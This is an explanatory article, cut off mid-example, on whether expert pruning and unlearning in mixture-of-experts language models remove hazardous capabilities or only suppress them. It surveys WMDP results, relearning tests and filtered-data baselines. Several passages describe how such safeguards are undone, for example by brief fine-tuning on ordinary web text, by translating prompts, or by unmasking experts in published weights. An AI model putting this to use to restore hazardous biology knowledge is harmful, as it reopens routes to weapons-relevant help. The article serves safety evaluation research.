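# Does pruning or specialising a mixture-of-experts model remove capabilities or only suppress them?

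## How mixture-of-experts models work and what counts as removing a capability

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model is a language model in which many layers contain parallel subnetworks, called experts. In each of these layers, a small trained component called the router selects a few experts to process each piece of text. This design lets developers give a model many more parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that training adjusts and that determine the model's output) without a proportional increase in computation per word. The DeepSeek and Qwen model families both use it.

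Experts are separate blocks of weights, so an engineer can delete some of them from a finished model and keep the rest. This is called expert pruning, and engineers usually do it to save memory. A model pruned to keep one domain, such as coding, at the expense of others is a specialist. Some researchers also see a use for pruning in safety. If a model's knowledge of dangerous pathogens were stored in a few experts, deleting those experts would remove that knowledge. It is uncertain how often deletion works that way, because a model can stop showing a capability while the weights behind it remain, and one capability can depend on several parts of a network at once.

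### From router scores to a layer's output

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer of a transformer, the standard architecture, an attention step mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector, and a feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. An MoE layer replaces that single feed-forward network with a pool of experts, each an ordinary feed-forward network with its own weights. The sparse form of the layer dates back to *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017), which put layers with up to thousands of experts into an older type of language model.

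The router holds one row of weights for each expert. For every token it multiplies the token's vector by each row, which gives one score per expert. It keeps the k highest scores and discards the others; engineers call this top-k selection. A function called softmax then turns the surviving scores into gate weights, positive shares that add up to 1: it raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. Only the selected experts run. The layer multiplies the output of each by its gate weight and adds the products together:

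y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), summed over the k selected experts i

Here x is the token's vector as it enters the layer, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, gᵢ(x) is its gate weight, and y is the result. An expert outside the top k has a gate weight of zero, so the computer can skip it.

Mixtral 8x7B, an open model described in *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024), has eight experts in each of its 32 layers and runs two of the eight for each token. It has 47 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion for any one token. Later designs use many more experts and make each one smaller. *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) explains that this gives the router more combinations to choose from. A router that picks two of 16 experts has 120 possible pairs, while one that picks eight of 64 quarter-sized experts has about 4.4 billion possible sets, with the same amount of computation.

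Training does not aim to give each expert its own subject, such as biology or law, although the word "expert" suggests this. Shazeer and colleagues found that an unconstrained router tends to send nearly everything to the same few experts, which then improve faster and receive still more tokens, so they added a penalty for uneven use. The penalty encourages the router to spread tokens across experts regardless of topic. When Jiang and colleagues counted which experts Mixtral used for biology abstracts, philosophy papers and scientific papers in LaTeX, the distributions were very similar. The patterns they did see were closer to syntax. For instance, the indentation in computer code went to the same experts each time, especially in the first and last layers. Other models may divide the work differently, but we can't assume in advance that a given subject has its own expert.

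### The parts that every token uses

Much of an MoE model lies outside the pool of experts that the router chooses from. Every token passes through the embedding table, the attention steps and the final component that turns a vector into a prediction of the next token. Some models also have shared experts, which process every token whatever the router's scores. Dai and colleagues included them to hold common knowledge that the other experts would otherwise each have to store. They call those other experts routed experts. According to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), the model Qwen3-235B-A22B has 128 experts per layer, runs eight per token and has no shared expert.

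Dai and colleagues tested how much one of their models depended on its shared expert. The model had two billion parameters. Each layer had one shared expert and 63 routed experts, seven of which ran for each token. The researchers switched off the shared expert and let the router pick an eighth routed one, which kept the amount of computation the same. The average loss per token on the Pile, a large collection of text, rose from 1.808 to 2.414. Perplexity, the exponential of that loss, rose from about 6.1 to about 11.2. A perplexity of 6 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. The routed experts could not replace the shared one, at least not without further training, which the experiment did not include.

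Expert pruning leaves all of these common parts unchanged. *Prune, Don't Merge* (Rasymas and Kvedaras, 2026) describes the operation on Qwen3-30B, a model with 48 MoE layers, each with 128 experts, eight of which are active per token. The model uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, but all of them must be held in GPU memory, where they take up 61.1 gigabytes. Pruning reduces this memory use. Rasymas and Kvedaras deleted a quarter or half of the experts in every MoE layer, along with the matching rows of the router, leaving 96 or 64 experts per layer. The router still chose eight experts per token from those that remained.

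To decide which experts to delete, an engineer runs a sample of text, called the calibration data, through the model and records what each expert contributes. The model does not learn from this text. Rasymas and Kvedaras, who work for the web-hosting company Hostinger, used 5,666 conversations from the company's products, and at least 68% of that text was English. The choice of sample matters because an expert that is useful only for text missing from the calibration data will look idle and may be deleted. Engineers also use this effect deliberately to make specialist models.

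### One token, three experts

An example shows what deleting an expert does and what it has in common with only changing the routing. Suppose a layer has three experts, A, B and C, and the router selects the two with the highest scores for each token. For one token, the scores are 2.0 for A, 1.0 for B and 0.5 for C, so the router selects A and B. Raising e to their scores gives 7.39 and 2.72, which sum to 10.11, so the gate weights are 7.39/10.11 = 0.73 for A and 2.72/10.11 = 0.27 for B.

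Deleting A leaves the router with only B and C, whose gate weights become 0.62 and 0.38. The layer still produces an output of the usual form and the model runs without an error, but the token receives a different transformation from the one learned in training. If A, B and C output the single numbers 10, 4 and 2 instead of long vectors, deleting A would reduce the layer's output from 8.4 to 3.2.

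Suppose instead that A stays in the model but someone alters the router so that A's score for this token drops to 0.2. B and C again have the two highest scores and receive 0.62 and 0.38.

| Change to the layer | Score of A | Selected experts | Gate weights | Weights of A in the file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | A and B | 0.73 and 0.27 | yes |
| A deleted | none | B and C | 0.62 and 0.38 | no |
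| A's score lowered | 0.2 | B and C | 0.62 and 0.38 | yes |

For this token, the last two versions of the layer produce the same output. In one version, a person with access to the file could restore A at full strength by undoing the change to the router, but in the other they could not, because A is no longer in the file.

Whether the match is exact depends on the order of operations. Mixtral applies softmax after the selection, so a discarded score has no further effect. In Dai and colleagues' formula, softmax runs over all the routed experts first, and the selected ones keep their shares without rescaling. With A's score at 0.2, B and C would then receive 0.49 and 0.30, because A still takes up part of the total; with A deleted, they would receive 0.62 and 0.38 as before. The ratio of B to C is the same in both cases, but their combined output is smaller when A is present. *Distribution-Consistent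 Inference for Dynamic Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists both conventions, along with routers that replace softmax with a sigmoid function, which converts each score separately.

The router computes new scores for each token, so an expert it doesn't select for one token may be selected for the next. An engineer can keep expert A from ever being used by setting its score to minus infinity on every token before selection. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, compared this kind of masking with physically deleting the same experts. Where they measured both, the test scores agreed to within one standard error.

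### Unused, deleted or removed

The example separates the first two of three outcomes that are easy to confuse when one sees only a model's answers.

The expert may be present but unused. Its weights are intact, but the router no longer sends it the tokens it used to process. This can happen by accident during unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model lose chosen knowledge while keeping the rest. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SEUF*, applied standard unlearning methods to MoE models and found that the router drifted away from the experts that had handled the target subject and towards experts that had little to do with it. Measured knowledge fell, but by the researchers' account the router was bypassing the experts that held it. They call this "fake unlearning".

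A capability may also survive the removal of an expert, or return easily, through other parts of the model. Other experts can hold overlapping knowledge. Dai and colleagues tested for this redundancy by blocking each token's highest-scoring routed experts and letting the router choose among the rest. Loss rose less in an older design with fewer, larger experts than in their own model, which they take as a sign that the older design's experts duplicated one another more. The parts of the model that every token uses can also hold some of the knowledge. Jin and colleagues trained a model to concentrate hazardous knowledge in a few added experts, then deleted those experts. Some of the knowledge remained in the original experts, the attention weights and the shared experts, so they had to add a separate clean-up step.

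The last possibility is that the capability itself is gone. A model whose answers show no trace of a capability may still regain it after brief fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a comparatively small amount of new data. A capability therefore counts as removed if restoring it takes about as much training as teaching it to a comparable model that never had it. It counts as suppressed if it no longer shows in the model's behaviour but the weights that support it remain and a little fine-tuning restores it. Suppression includes cases where the router doesn't select an intact expert, and cases where an expert has been deleted but the rest of the network can soon take over its work. The amount of training needed is a matter of degree, so a real model can fall anywhere between removal and suppression.

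No model could meet a stricter definition of removal under which the capability could never return. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at best make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently onerous. Even a model that never learned chemistry can still learn it. Models differ in how much fine-tuning they need to do so, and a test score alone does not measure that.

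Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, define removal and suppression differently. They are concerned with training data, often for legal reasons such as privacy or copyright. For them, removal means taking away the influence of particular data on a model's parameters, and suppression means keeping certain content out of its outputs. Researchers call retraining a model from scratch without the data the "gold standard" for removal. Bogen and colleagues put the phrase in quotation marks because even this expensive procedure doesn't guarantee what the model will output. A model trained without a single picture of Spiderman might still produce something that resembles him, because models generalise from the rest of their data. Their point also applies to capabilities. A skill doesn't come from a list of files that could be deleted, and a network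 doesn't store it in one place as a database stores a record. But a model trained without the relevant data does provide the baseline for the cost definition, a comparable model that never had the capability.

### A test for hazardous knowledge

Much of the research on removal uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, each with four options, so guessing scores 25%. The questions deliberately avoid the most sensitive material and cover knowledge that precedes, borders on or forms a component of what a weapon-maker would need. The test relies on the assumption that a model without this knowledge will also lack much of what a weapon-maker would need.

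A high score on the test shows that a model can recognise correct answers, but Li and colleagues note that the model may still be unable to combine the facts into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) adds that a forced choice among four options does not show whether a model would give hazardous help in conversation. Current open models score well, with gpt-oss-120b at 86.3% and Qwen3-Coder at 83.2% on the biology questions in *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026).

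Li and colleagues take a low score as a sign that the model probably lacks the knowledge, but it may also mean that the model no longer works, a possibility that matters more for pruning. Jin and colleagues tried a crude unlearning method that trains a model to predict the target text badly, and the biology score of Qwen3.5 fell from 83.2% to 25.0%. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, also fell, from 82.4% to 28.1%, and it could no longer solve any of the school mathematics problems it was tested on. Researchers therefore report WMDP together with tests of general ability. Even when general ability holds up, a low WMDP score doesn't show whether a little fine-tuning would raise it again. One unlearned version of Qwen3.5 had dropped to 44.1% but returned to 78.3% after ordinary further training.

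### Hosted models and published weights

How much the difference between suppression and removal matters depends on who holds the weights. In a hosted model, the provider runs the network on its own machines and controls the weights and the router, while users only send and receive text. If the provider masks an expert, no prompt can unmask it, so for users masking has the same effect as removal. Lowering the expert's scores by retraining the router is weaker protection, since the scores still depend on the input and an unusual prompt might raise them again. For this setting, Li and colleagues proposed that providers unlearn hazardous knowledge before serving a model to the public and give the unrestricted version to approved users, such as virologists and security professionals. Keeping the full weights is an advantage here because the provider can still serve those approved users.

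The protection can fail if the provider lets customers fine-tune the hosted model on their own data, because harmful training examples can restore the knowledge. But the provider can inspect those examples or run the unlearning again afterwards. It can also correct a mistake later by patching or withdrawing the model.

None of this holds once a developer publishes the weights. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) calls a model open-weight if its weights are freely available to download, so others can use and modify it beyond the developer's control. Anyone with the file can delete a mask, restore a router row or fine-tune the whole network, and the developer can neither see this happen nor recall the copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* counts thousands of published text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. *International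 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that many users will lack the skill or motive to do harm, and that the concern is the determined minority. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can also weaken a model's safety training by accident. Leaving an expert unused in published weights therefore offers almost no protection, and the protection from deleting it depends on how hard it is to rebuild what the expert did.

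Even thorough removal does little to keep a capability from people who can download the original model. Rasymas and Kvedaras pruned Qwen3-30B, whose complete weights are public. Someone who wants a capability that such a pruned copy lacks can download the full model for free instead of fine-tuning the copy. *Beam Model Technical Report* applies the same reasoning to a new release, and judges its contribution to biological-weapons capability by what it adds to existing open models. By that standard, a pruned copy of a public model makes no difference. Pruning can still make sense for a company that hosts the smaller model for its own customers, who see only the pruned version. For pruning to keep a capability from people who download weights, the developer has to withhold the full model and publish only the pruned one, as Jin and colleagues propose.

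## How relearning tests and filtered training data tell removal from suppression

To tell removal from suppression, researchers need to measure how much training it takes to restore a capability, and they need a model that never had it for comparison. In a relearning test, they fine-tune the modified model on a limited amount of data and check how much of the lost capability returns. They create the comparison model by training it on data with the relevant material filtered out. Most of this research used dense models, which have no separate experts, and it studied unlearning more often than pruning.

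### Why a low score does not settle the matter

Unlearning can lower a model's test score without removing the knowledge being tested. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, applied two unlearning methods to two small chat models, Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B. One method, LLMU, trains a model to predict the target text badly while keeping its behaviour on other text close to the original. After LLMU, Llama's score on the WMDP biology questions fell from 71.0% to 3.0%. Guessing would score about 25%, so lack of knowledge can't explain the result. The model gave a usable answer to only about one question in twenty. Of those answers, 59.4% were right, although the questions may have been easy. Translating the questions into Hindi raised the overall score to 37.4% with no further change to the weights.

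A multiple-choice score can also be too high. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always picking the longest option scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions, so they made two harder versions of the test. For the first, they dropped every question that three other language models could guess from the options alone, which left 868. For the second, they hid the list of options and compared the probabilities the model assigned to each answer separately.

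Even a perfect test of a model's answers would not be enough to tell removal from suppression. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on a billion tokens of English and a billion tokens of Korean, and another of the same design on only the English. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the English-only model's predictions on both languages, until the difference was close to zero and no test of their outputs could have told the models apart. But when the researchers fine-tuned both on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only model. They saw the same pattern in models that had or had not learned multiplication and division. The weights still held something useful for the lost skill that did not show in the outputs.

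### Testing on facts left out of the fine-tuning

A simple relearning test, such as fine-tuning a model on biology questions and then asking it those same questions, can't show whether the model recovered old knowledge or learned the answers for the first time. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) presents a test that distinguishes the two.

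They start from a definition of what it means to remove a fact. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The answer is 1948. If unlearning has removed this fact, the resulting weights should not differ in any predictable way from the weights that the same procedure would have produced in a world where the answer was 1949. In symbols:

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

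Here θ is the model's weights after the original training, U is the unlearning procedure, and Y is the answer to the question. I is the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If it is zero, no method could recover the answer from the unlearned weights.

To test whether unlearned facts remain in a model's weights, Deeb and Roger collected facts that give no clues to one another, such as the years of major events in the 20th century. They split the facts into five parts of 157 each and applied unlearning to all five. Then they fine-tuned the model on four parts and tested it on the fifth. The fine-tuning data neither contained nor hinted at the test answers, so the model could only do well if its weights still held those facts. The test works because unlearning hid all five parts in the same way, so fine-tuning that undoes the hiding for four of them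 tends to undo it for the fifth.

The researchers ran this test mainly on Llama 3 8B with three unlearning methods. One trained the model to predict the target facts badly, another trained it on wrong answers, and the third was Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). RMU disturbs the vectors inside the network when the model reads target text and keeps them steady for other text. Li and colleagues published it together with WMDP. Deeb and Roger measured the result as a recovery rate:

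recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning

When unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other subjects by no more than 5%, the recovery rate for facts learned in pretraining was at least 88% with every method, so most of the knowledge was still in the model. Stronger unlearning did not change this much. In one series with RMU, the researchers increased its strength until accuracy on other subjects fell to 25%, and fine-tuning still recovered much of the target knowledge.

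Even a model that only guesses has a recovery rate above zero. If the original model scores 75% on a four-choice test, guessing scores 25% on average, which is a recovery rate of 25/75, or 33%. A rate of 88% is far above what guessing would produce.

Deeb and Roger also checked that the fine-tuning itself was not teaching the model the answers. They made a list of random names and invented birth years, then fine-tuned a model that had never seen the list on four parts of it. The model scored at most 31.2% on the fifth part, only slightly better than guessing. They then taught a model the whole list by fine-tuning and tried to unlearn it. This time, two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%, so they had removed most of what the model had learned, while RMU still left most of it recoverable. Facts from a short round of fine-tuning seem to be easier to remove than facts from pretraining.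 Studies that test unlearning on invented facts may therefore make it look more thorough than it would be for real hazardous knowledge.

A high recovery rate is strong evidence that the knowledge remained, but a low one doesn't prove that it is gone. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, fine-tuning on some facts might not uncover the others. Deeb and Roger also point out that their test doesn't suit skills such as coding, because practice on some programming tasks helps with nearly all others, so the tasks can't be split into independent parts as a list of dates can. This matters for pruned specialists, which often lose whole skills and not only facts.

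### Recovery without any of the lost material

Fine-tuning on unrelated text also avoids teaching the model the answers, and it is easier for an attacker because it requires no hazardous data. Doshi and Stickland fine-tuned their unlearned models on OpenWebText, a general collection of web pages, for 1,000 steps, which took about 20 minutes on one GPU.

| Model and unlearning method | Original WMDP biology score | After unlearning | After fine-tuning on web text |
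|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, LLMU | 66.3% | 18.5% | 66.2% |
| Zephyr, RMU | 66.3% | 14.6% | 65.7% |
| Llama, LLMU | 71.0% | 3.0% | 72.7% |
| Llama, RMU | 71.0% | 10.8% | 72.0% |

Every model returned almost exactly to its original score. On a separate biology test, 100 steps were enough in most cases. A general web collection will contain some biology, but such a short run is unlikely to have taught the models the subject from scratch. Doshi and Stickland conclude that unlearning had added a filter that blocked harmful questions but left the underlying knowledge intact. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) also found that a small amount of fine-tuning on unrelated text largely reversed unlearning.

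*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) proposes an explanation for why fine-tuning can restore unlearned knowledge. The vectors inside a network vary a lot along a few directions and only a little along many others. According to the paper, existing unlearning methods mostly change the vectors along the few dominant directions, and further fine-tuning reverses those changes easily, while changes along the minor directions are harder to reverse. The paper's own unlearning method targets the minor directions, and less knowledge came back on WMDP than with earlier methods. This supports the explanation, but a model that recovers less knowledge has not necessarily lost it.

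### Models that never saw the material

Relearning tests can show that a model has kept a capability, but they can't easily show that it has lost one. Whether 1,000 steps of fine-tuning is a fast recovery depends on how long a model would need to learn the capability for the first time. Researchers can measure that by fine-tuning a model whose training data was filtered to exclude material that teaches the capability.

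O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch to test how well models trained on filtered data withstand fine-tuning. They used another language model to list key terms from scientific papers related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two of these terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder filter sent some of the flagged documents to a trained classifier and kept those it judged harmless. Each model, including one given unfiltered data, was trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models scored much lower than the unfiltered model on questions about hazardous biology and about the same on unrelated tests.

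The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of papers related to biological threats. This took about 10,000 steps and 17 hours on two GPUs. The filtered models resisted relearning throughout. The researchers estimated that this resistance lasted more than ten times as long as that of models protected by the best methods developers apply after training. One of these methods, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models' scores in hazardous biology, as one would expect if those models had no hidden knowledge to uncover.

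A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Filtering had left their general ability to read and reason about biology intact, so a search tool could supply the missing facts. Circuit breaking prevented the models from using the abstracts, and combining it with filtering gave better protection than either alone. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. For a hosted model, the ability to use supplied text can be useful, since a provider could connect a database of sensitive information for approved users only.

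The 305 million tokens are only about 0.06% of the tokens used to pretrain the models. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could probably run several thousand more. They suspect that finding good data would be harder for an attacker. Creating the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000.

### What a filtered model can and cannot serve as a reference for

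The main drawback of a filtered model is that it has to be trained from scratch, which few people outside a large company could do for an MoE model with 30 billion parameters. Running the filter took less than 1% of the computation in O'Brien and colleagues' project. They published their filtered and unfiltered models for others to use, but these are dense models and so don't provide a matching reference for Qwen3-30B.

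Filters also make mistakes. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from occasional phrases in its English training documents. A filter that judges whole documents would either miss such phrases or throw out a lot of useful English. Rathi and Radford instead filtered individual tokens, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest model with token filtering predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. Because filtered models can differ this much in what they learned, whether a pruned model appears to have lost a capability fully or only partly may depend on which filtered model it is compared with.

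A model that has never learned something can still learn it more easily than a model trained to resist learning it. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found this in *DETER*, where they filtered medical documents out of the training data. While one model trained on the remaining text, they added a step after every 50 ordinary ones that made it worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They then counted how many tokens of PubMed, a collection of medical papers, each model needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. At about a billion parameters, the model trained with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens, while the one with the extra steps needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. A filtered model is therefore a baseline for removal, but it doesn't set an upper limit on how hard relearning can be.

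Glarou and Jaggi's figure of 0.10 million tokens is far lower than the 305 million that O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood, but the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts the text of medical papers, which can probably improve quickly as the model picks up their style and vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues tested specific facts, which a model has to learn one by one. How much fine-tuning a filtered model withstands depends on the test, so a pruned model and its reference need the same test.

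Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering toxic text out of the training data did not consistently make models harder to fine-tune into bad behaviour. They suspect that facts come from a small number of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness doesn't depend on precise knowledge. A filtered model may therefore be a poor reference for refusals and similar behaviour.

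### Can unlearning match a filtered model?

Lee and colleagues came closest by using distillation, in which a "student" model trains to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher". They made a model unlearn either Korean or multiplication and division, then used it as the teacher for a student that started from random weights. The student learned the useful skills but relearned the unwanted one much more slowly than its teacher did, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. Training on the teacher's outputs passed on its behaviour but not whatever in its weights made relearning fast.

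Training a student from random weights costs a lot, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model only partly and then repairing it by distillation. They call this method UNDO and set the starting weights with a formula:

θ_perturbed = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + α β N

θ_suppressed is the unlearned model's weights, N is random noise and β is the scale of the noise. α runs from 0, which leaves the weights unchanged, to 1, which replaces them with noise. Larger values of α made the model more resistant to relearning, but it took more computation to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model trained on filtered data with 60–80% of the computation, and needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

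The results were less clear on a realistic task. When Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, an existing model from Google, hazardous knowledge, as measured by WMDP, returned more slowly. But the model also scored 4.88% lower on the general exam MMLU, and some other methods struck a similar balance between slowing relearning and preserving general ability. The researchers think their distillation was too short, because it used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. It is still unknown whether a longer run would solve the problem for a large model.

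These experiments suggest caution about expert pruning, which permanently deletes some weights but leaves the rest at their trained values, like those of the bilingual model that had learned to imitate an English-only one. The remaining weights may or may not contain enough to make relearning fast. Lee and colleagues did not test pruning, so only a relearning test on the pruned model itself can show which is true.

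*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) presents a method that slows relearning more than several older ones but falls short of retraining without the data. The method was tested on TOFU, a set of invented facts that a model learns by fine-tuning, so it may do less well on knowledge from pretraining. A survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), places most gradient-based unlearning methods at its lowest level, behavioural suppression. The best results come from methods that change what a model learns or where in its weights the knowledge is stored. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues train models that learn each sensitive subject in a removable module. Once the module is removed, these models closely track models trained on filtered data. Jin and colleagues report that their MoE model rose only from 32.4% to 42.8% on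 WMDP biology after 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning.

### A procedure for a pruned model

Anyone with the weights and a modest amount of computing power can apply most of this to a pruned model:

1. Score the original model on the target capability and on unrelated abilities. Leave out questions that a model can answer from the options alone.
2. Score the pruned model on the same tests. If its unrelated abilities have dropped just as much, a low target score means little.
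3. Fine-tune the pruned model on a fixed sample of target data and score it again. For factual knowledge, test it on facts that are not in the sample. Try several learning rates, which set the size of each training step, and keep the highest score, because a badly tuned attack makes removal look better than it is. Give the original model the same fine-tuning.
4. Score a comparable filtered model before and after the same fine-tuning. Ideally it has the same design and has gone through the same pruning.

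Roland and colleagues give a useful example of a fixed sample. They fine-tuned every model, whatever its size, on the same 512 sequences of text, about half a million tokens. They expect more data would restore part of the capability even in a filtered model, so the result holds only for the chosen amount. Testing several amounts gives a fuller picture. Fine-tuning another copy of the pruned model on unrelated text is also useful. If that alone restores the target score, the remaining weights almost certainly still held the capability, and the network only needed repair.

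Suppose two pruned models, P and Q, both come from an original that scores 80% on a four-choice test:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After the same fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 82% |
| Pruned model P | 30% | 75% |
| Pruned model Q | 30% | 36% |
| Filtered model | 29% | 35% |

The pruned models P and Q look the same before fine-tuning. Afterwards, the original model scores 47 points above the filtered model, which never learned the subject. P scores 40 points above the filtered model and Q scores 1 point above it, so P kept about 85% of the original's advantage and Q kept about 2%. At least for this amount of fine-tuning, pruning mostly suppressed the capability in P and nearly removed it in Q.

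Most public MoE models have no filtered version, so the last step is impossible for them. For factual knowledge, Deeb and Roger's split into independent facts is a partial substitute, because a model that never learned the facts should score close to guessing. For a skill such as coding or a language, fast recovery after training on unrelated text would still be good evidence of suppression. But slow recovery would be hard to interpret, since nobody would know how long a model without the skill takes to learn it.

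## How pruning methods choose which experts to delete

Engineers score each expert on the calibration data and delete those with the lowest scores. They can't try every combination because there are too many. For a layer with 256 experts, Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, put the number of ways to keep 128 of them at more than 10⁷⁵. The simplest score counts how often the router selects an expert. Newer scores also measure how much the expert's output matters when it is selected.

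### Halving DeepSeek-R1 for one domain

DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and 256 routed experts in each MoE layer. Even in 8-bit format it takes up about 750 gigabytes, so running it requires two servers with eight GPUs each. Dong and colleagues wanted a smaller version for users who need the model for only one kind of work.

Dong and colleagues first checked whether different kinds of work use different experts. They gave the model competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and programming problems, and ranked the experts in each layer by the total gate weight they received. The top 16 experts were largely different for the three subjects. The top 128 overlapped more, and early layers overlapped more than later ones. Routing in Mixtral, which has only eight experts per layer, hardly depended on the subject, but they suggest that a model with many small experts may divide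 its knowledge more finely.

A few examples were enough to find the experts that a subject uses most. On programming problems, the researchers found over 90% of the top 128 experts with five examples and about 99% with 25. Different tests in the same subject also led to similar selections. When the researchers picked the top 128 experts separately for four sets of competition mathematics problems, any two selections shared more than 84% of their experts, while two random selections of 128 from 256 would share about half.

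These overlap figures come from gate weights alone. To decide what to delete, Dong and colleagues used a fuller score, which they call EASY-EP:

score of expert i = Σ gᵢ(x) · ‖Eᵢ(x)‖ · (1 − cos(h, h′)), summed over all calibration tokens x

As before, gᵢ(x) is the gate weight and Eᵢ(x) is the expert's output. The bars stand for the length of a vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), so the first two factors measure the size of the expert's contribution to the layer's result. The last factor measures how much the routed experts changed the direction of the token's vector, by comparing the vector before their outputs are added, h, with the vector afterwards, h′. If the cosine is close to 1, the direction barely changed and the token contributes almost nothing to the expert's score. For example, an expert with a gate weight of 0.3 and an output of length 10 scores 0.3 × 10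 × 0.01 = 0.03 on a token with a cosine of 0.99, and 0.3 × 10 × 0.40 = 1.2 on a token with a cosine of 0.60.

The calibration data for each domain was 25 questions with DeepSeek-R1's own answers. The researchers kept the 128 highest-scoring experts in every layer and did no further training. The table gives the results, in per cent, for three of these specialists. The tests are AIME 2024 for mathematics, LiveCodeBench for coding, GPQA-Diamond for science, questions from the US medical licensing exam, a finance exam, and a set of tasks that the model carries out on an operating system.

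| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Science | Medicine | Finance | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.1 | 63.3 | 70.9 | 92.7 | 82.1 | 40.5 |
| Halved for mathematics | 79.2 | 46.1 | 46.9 | 46.4 | 58.2 | 3.5 |
| Halved for coding | 38.0 | 61.1 | 39.9 | 41.8 | 53.0 | 16.0 |
| Halved for science | 64.6 | 53.6 | 70.1 | 75.9 | 57.5 | 4.2 |

Each specialist kept nearly all of its ability in its own domain. The losses in other domains were large but uneven. The science specialist still answered three quarters of the medical questions, presumably because the two subjects use many of the same experts. The coding specialist still solved 38% of the AIME problems, which are so hard that a model with no mathematical ability would solve almost none. Dong and colleagues suspect that experts for general reasoning survived in all the specialists.

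The steepest drop, from 40.5% to 3.5% on operating-system tasks, is harder to interpret. The mathematics specialist may have lost the skill, or deleting experts may have disrupted a long chain of steps that a little fine-tuning would repair. Dong and colleagues left further training to future work, so their scores do not show which happened.

A capability can also disappear because of a poor choice of calibration data. When the researchers used CommonCrawl, a general collection of web pages, to choose which half of the experts to keep, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0% on both mathematics and coding, and 28.9% on science, where guessing would score about 25%. Data on the right subject could also give poor results. When they used pretraining documents about mathematics instead of questions and answers, the pruned model solved 29.3% of the AIME problems. The scoring rule matters too. With only 64 experts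 left in each layer, the mathematics specialist solved 72.8% of the AIME problems if the researchers used their full score and 2.7% if they ranked experts by gate weight. A pruned model can therefore fail a test that it would have passed with a different selection of the same number of experts.

### REAP and rarely used experts

Because EASY-EP adds up contributions over all tokens, an expert can earn a high score just by being selected often. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, take an average instead. Their method, Router-weighted Expert Activation Pruning (REAP), scores expert j as

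Sⱼ = (1/|Xⱼ|) Σ gⱼ(x) · ‖Eⱼ(x)‖, summed over the tokens x in Xⱼ

Xⱼ is the set of calibration tokens that the router sends to expert j, and |Xⱼ| is their number. So the score is the mean size of the expert's contribution over the tokens it processes.

An example with three experts shows the difference. For simplicity, each expert has the same gate weight and output length every time the router selects it.

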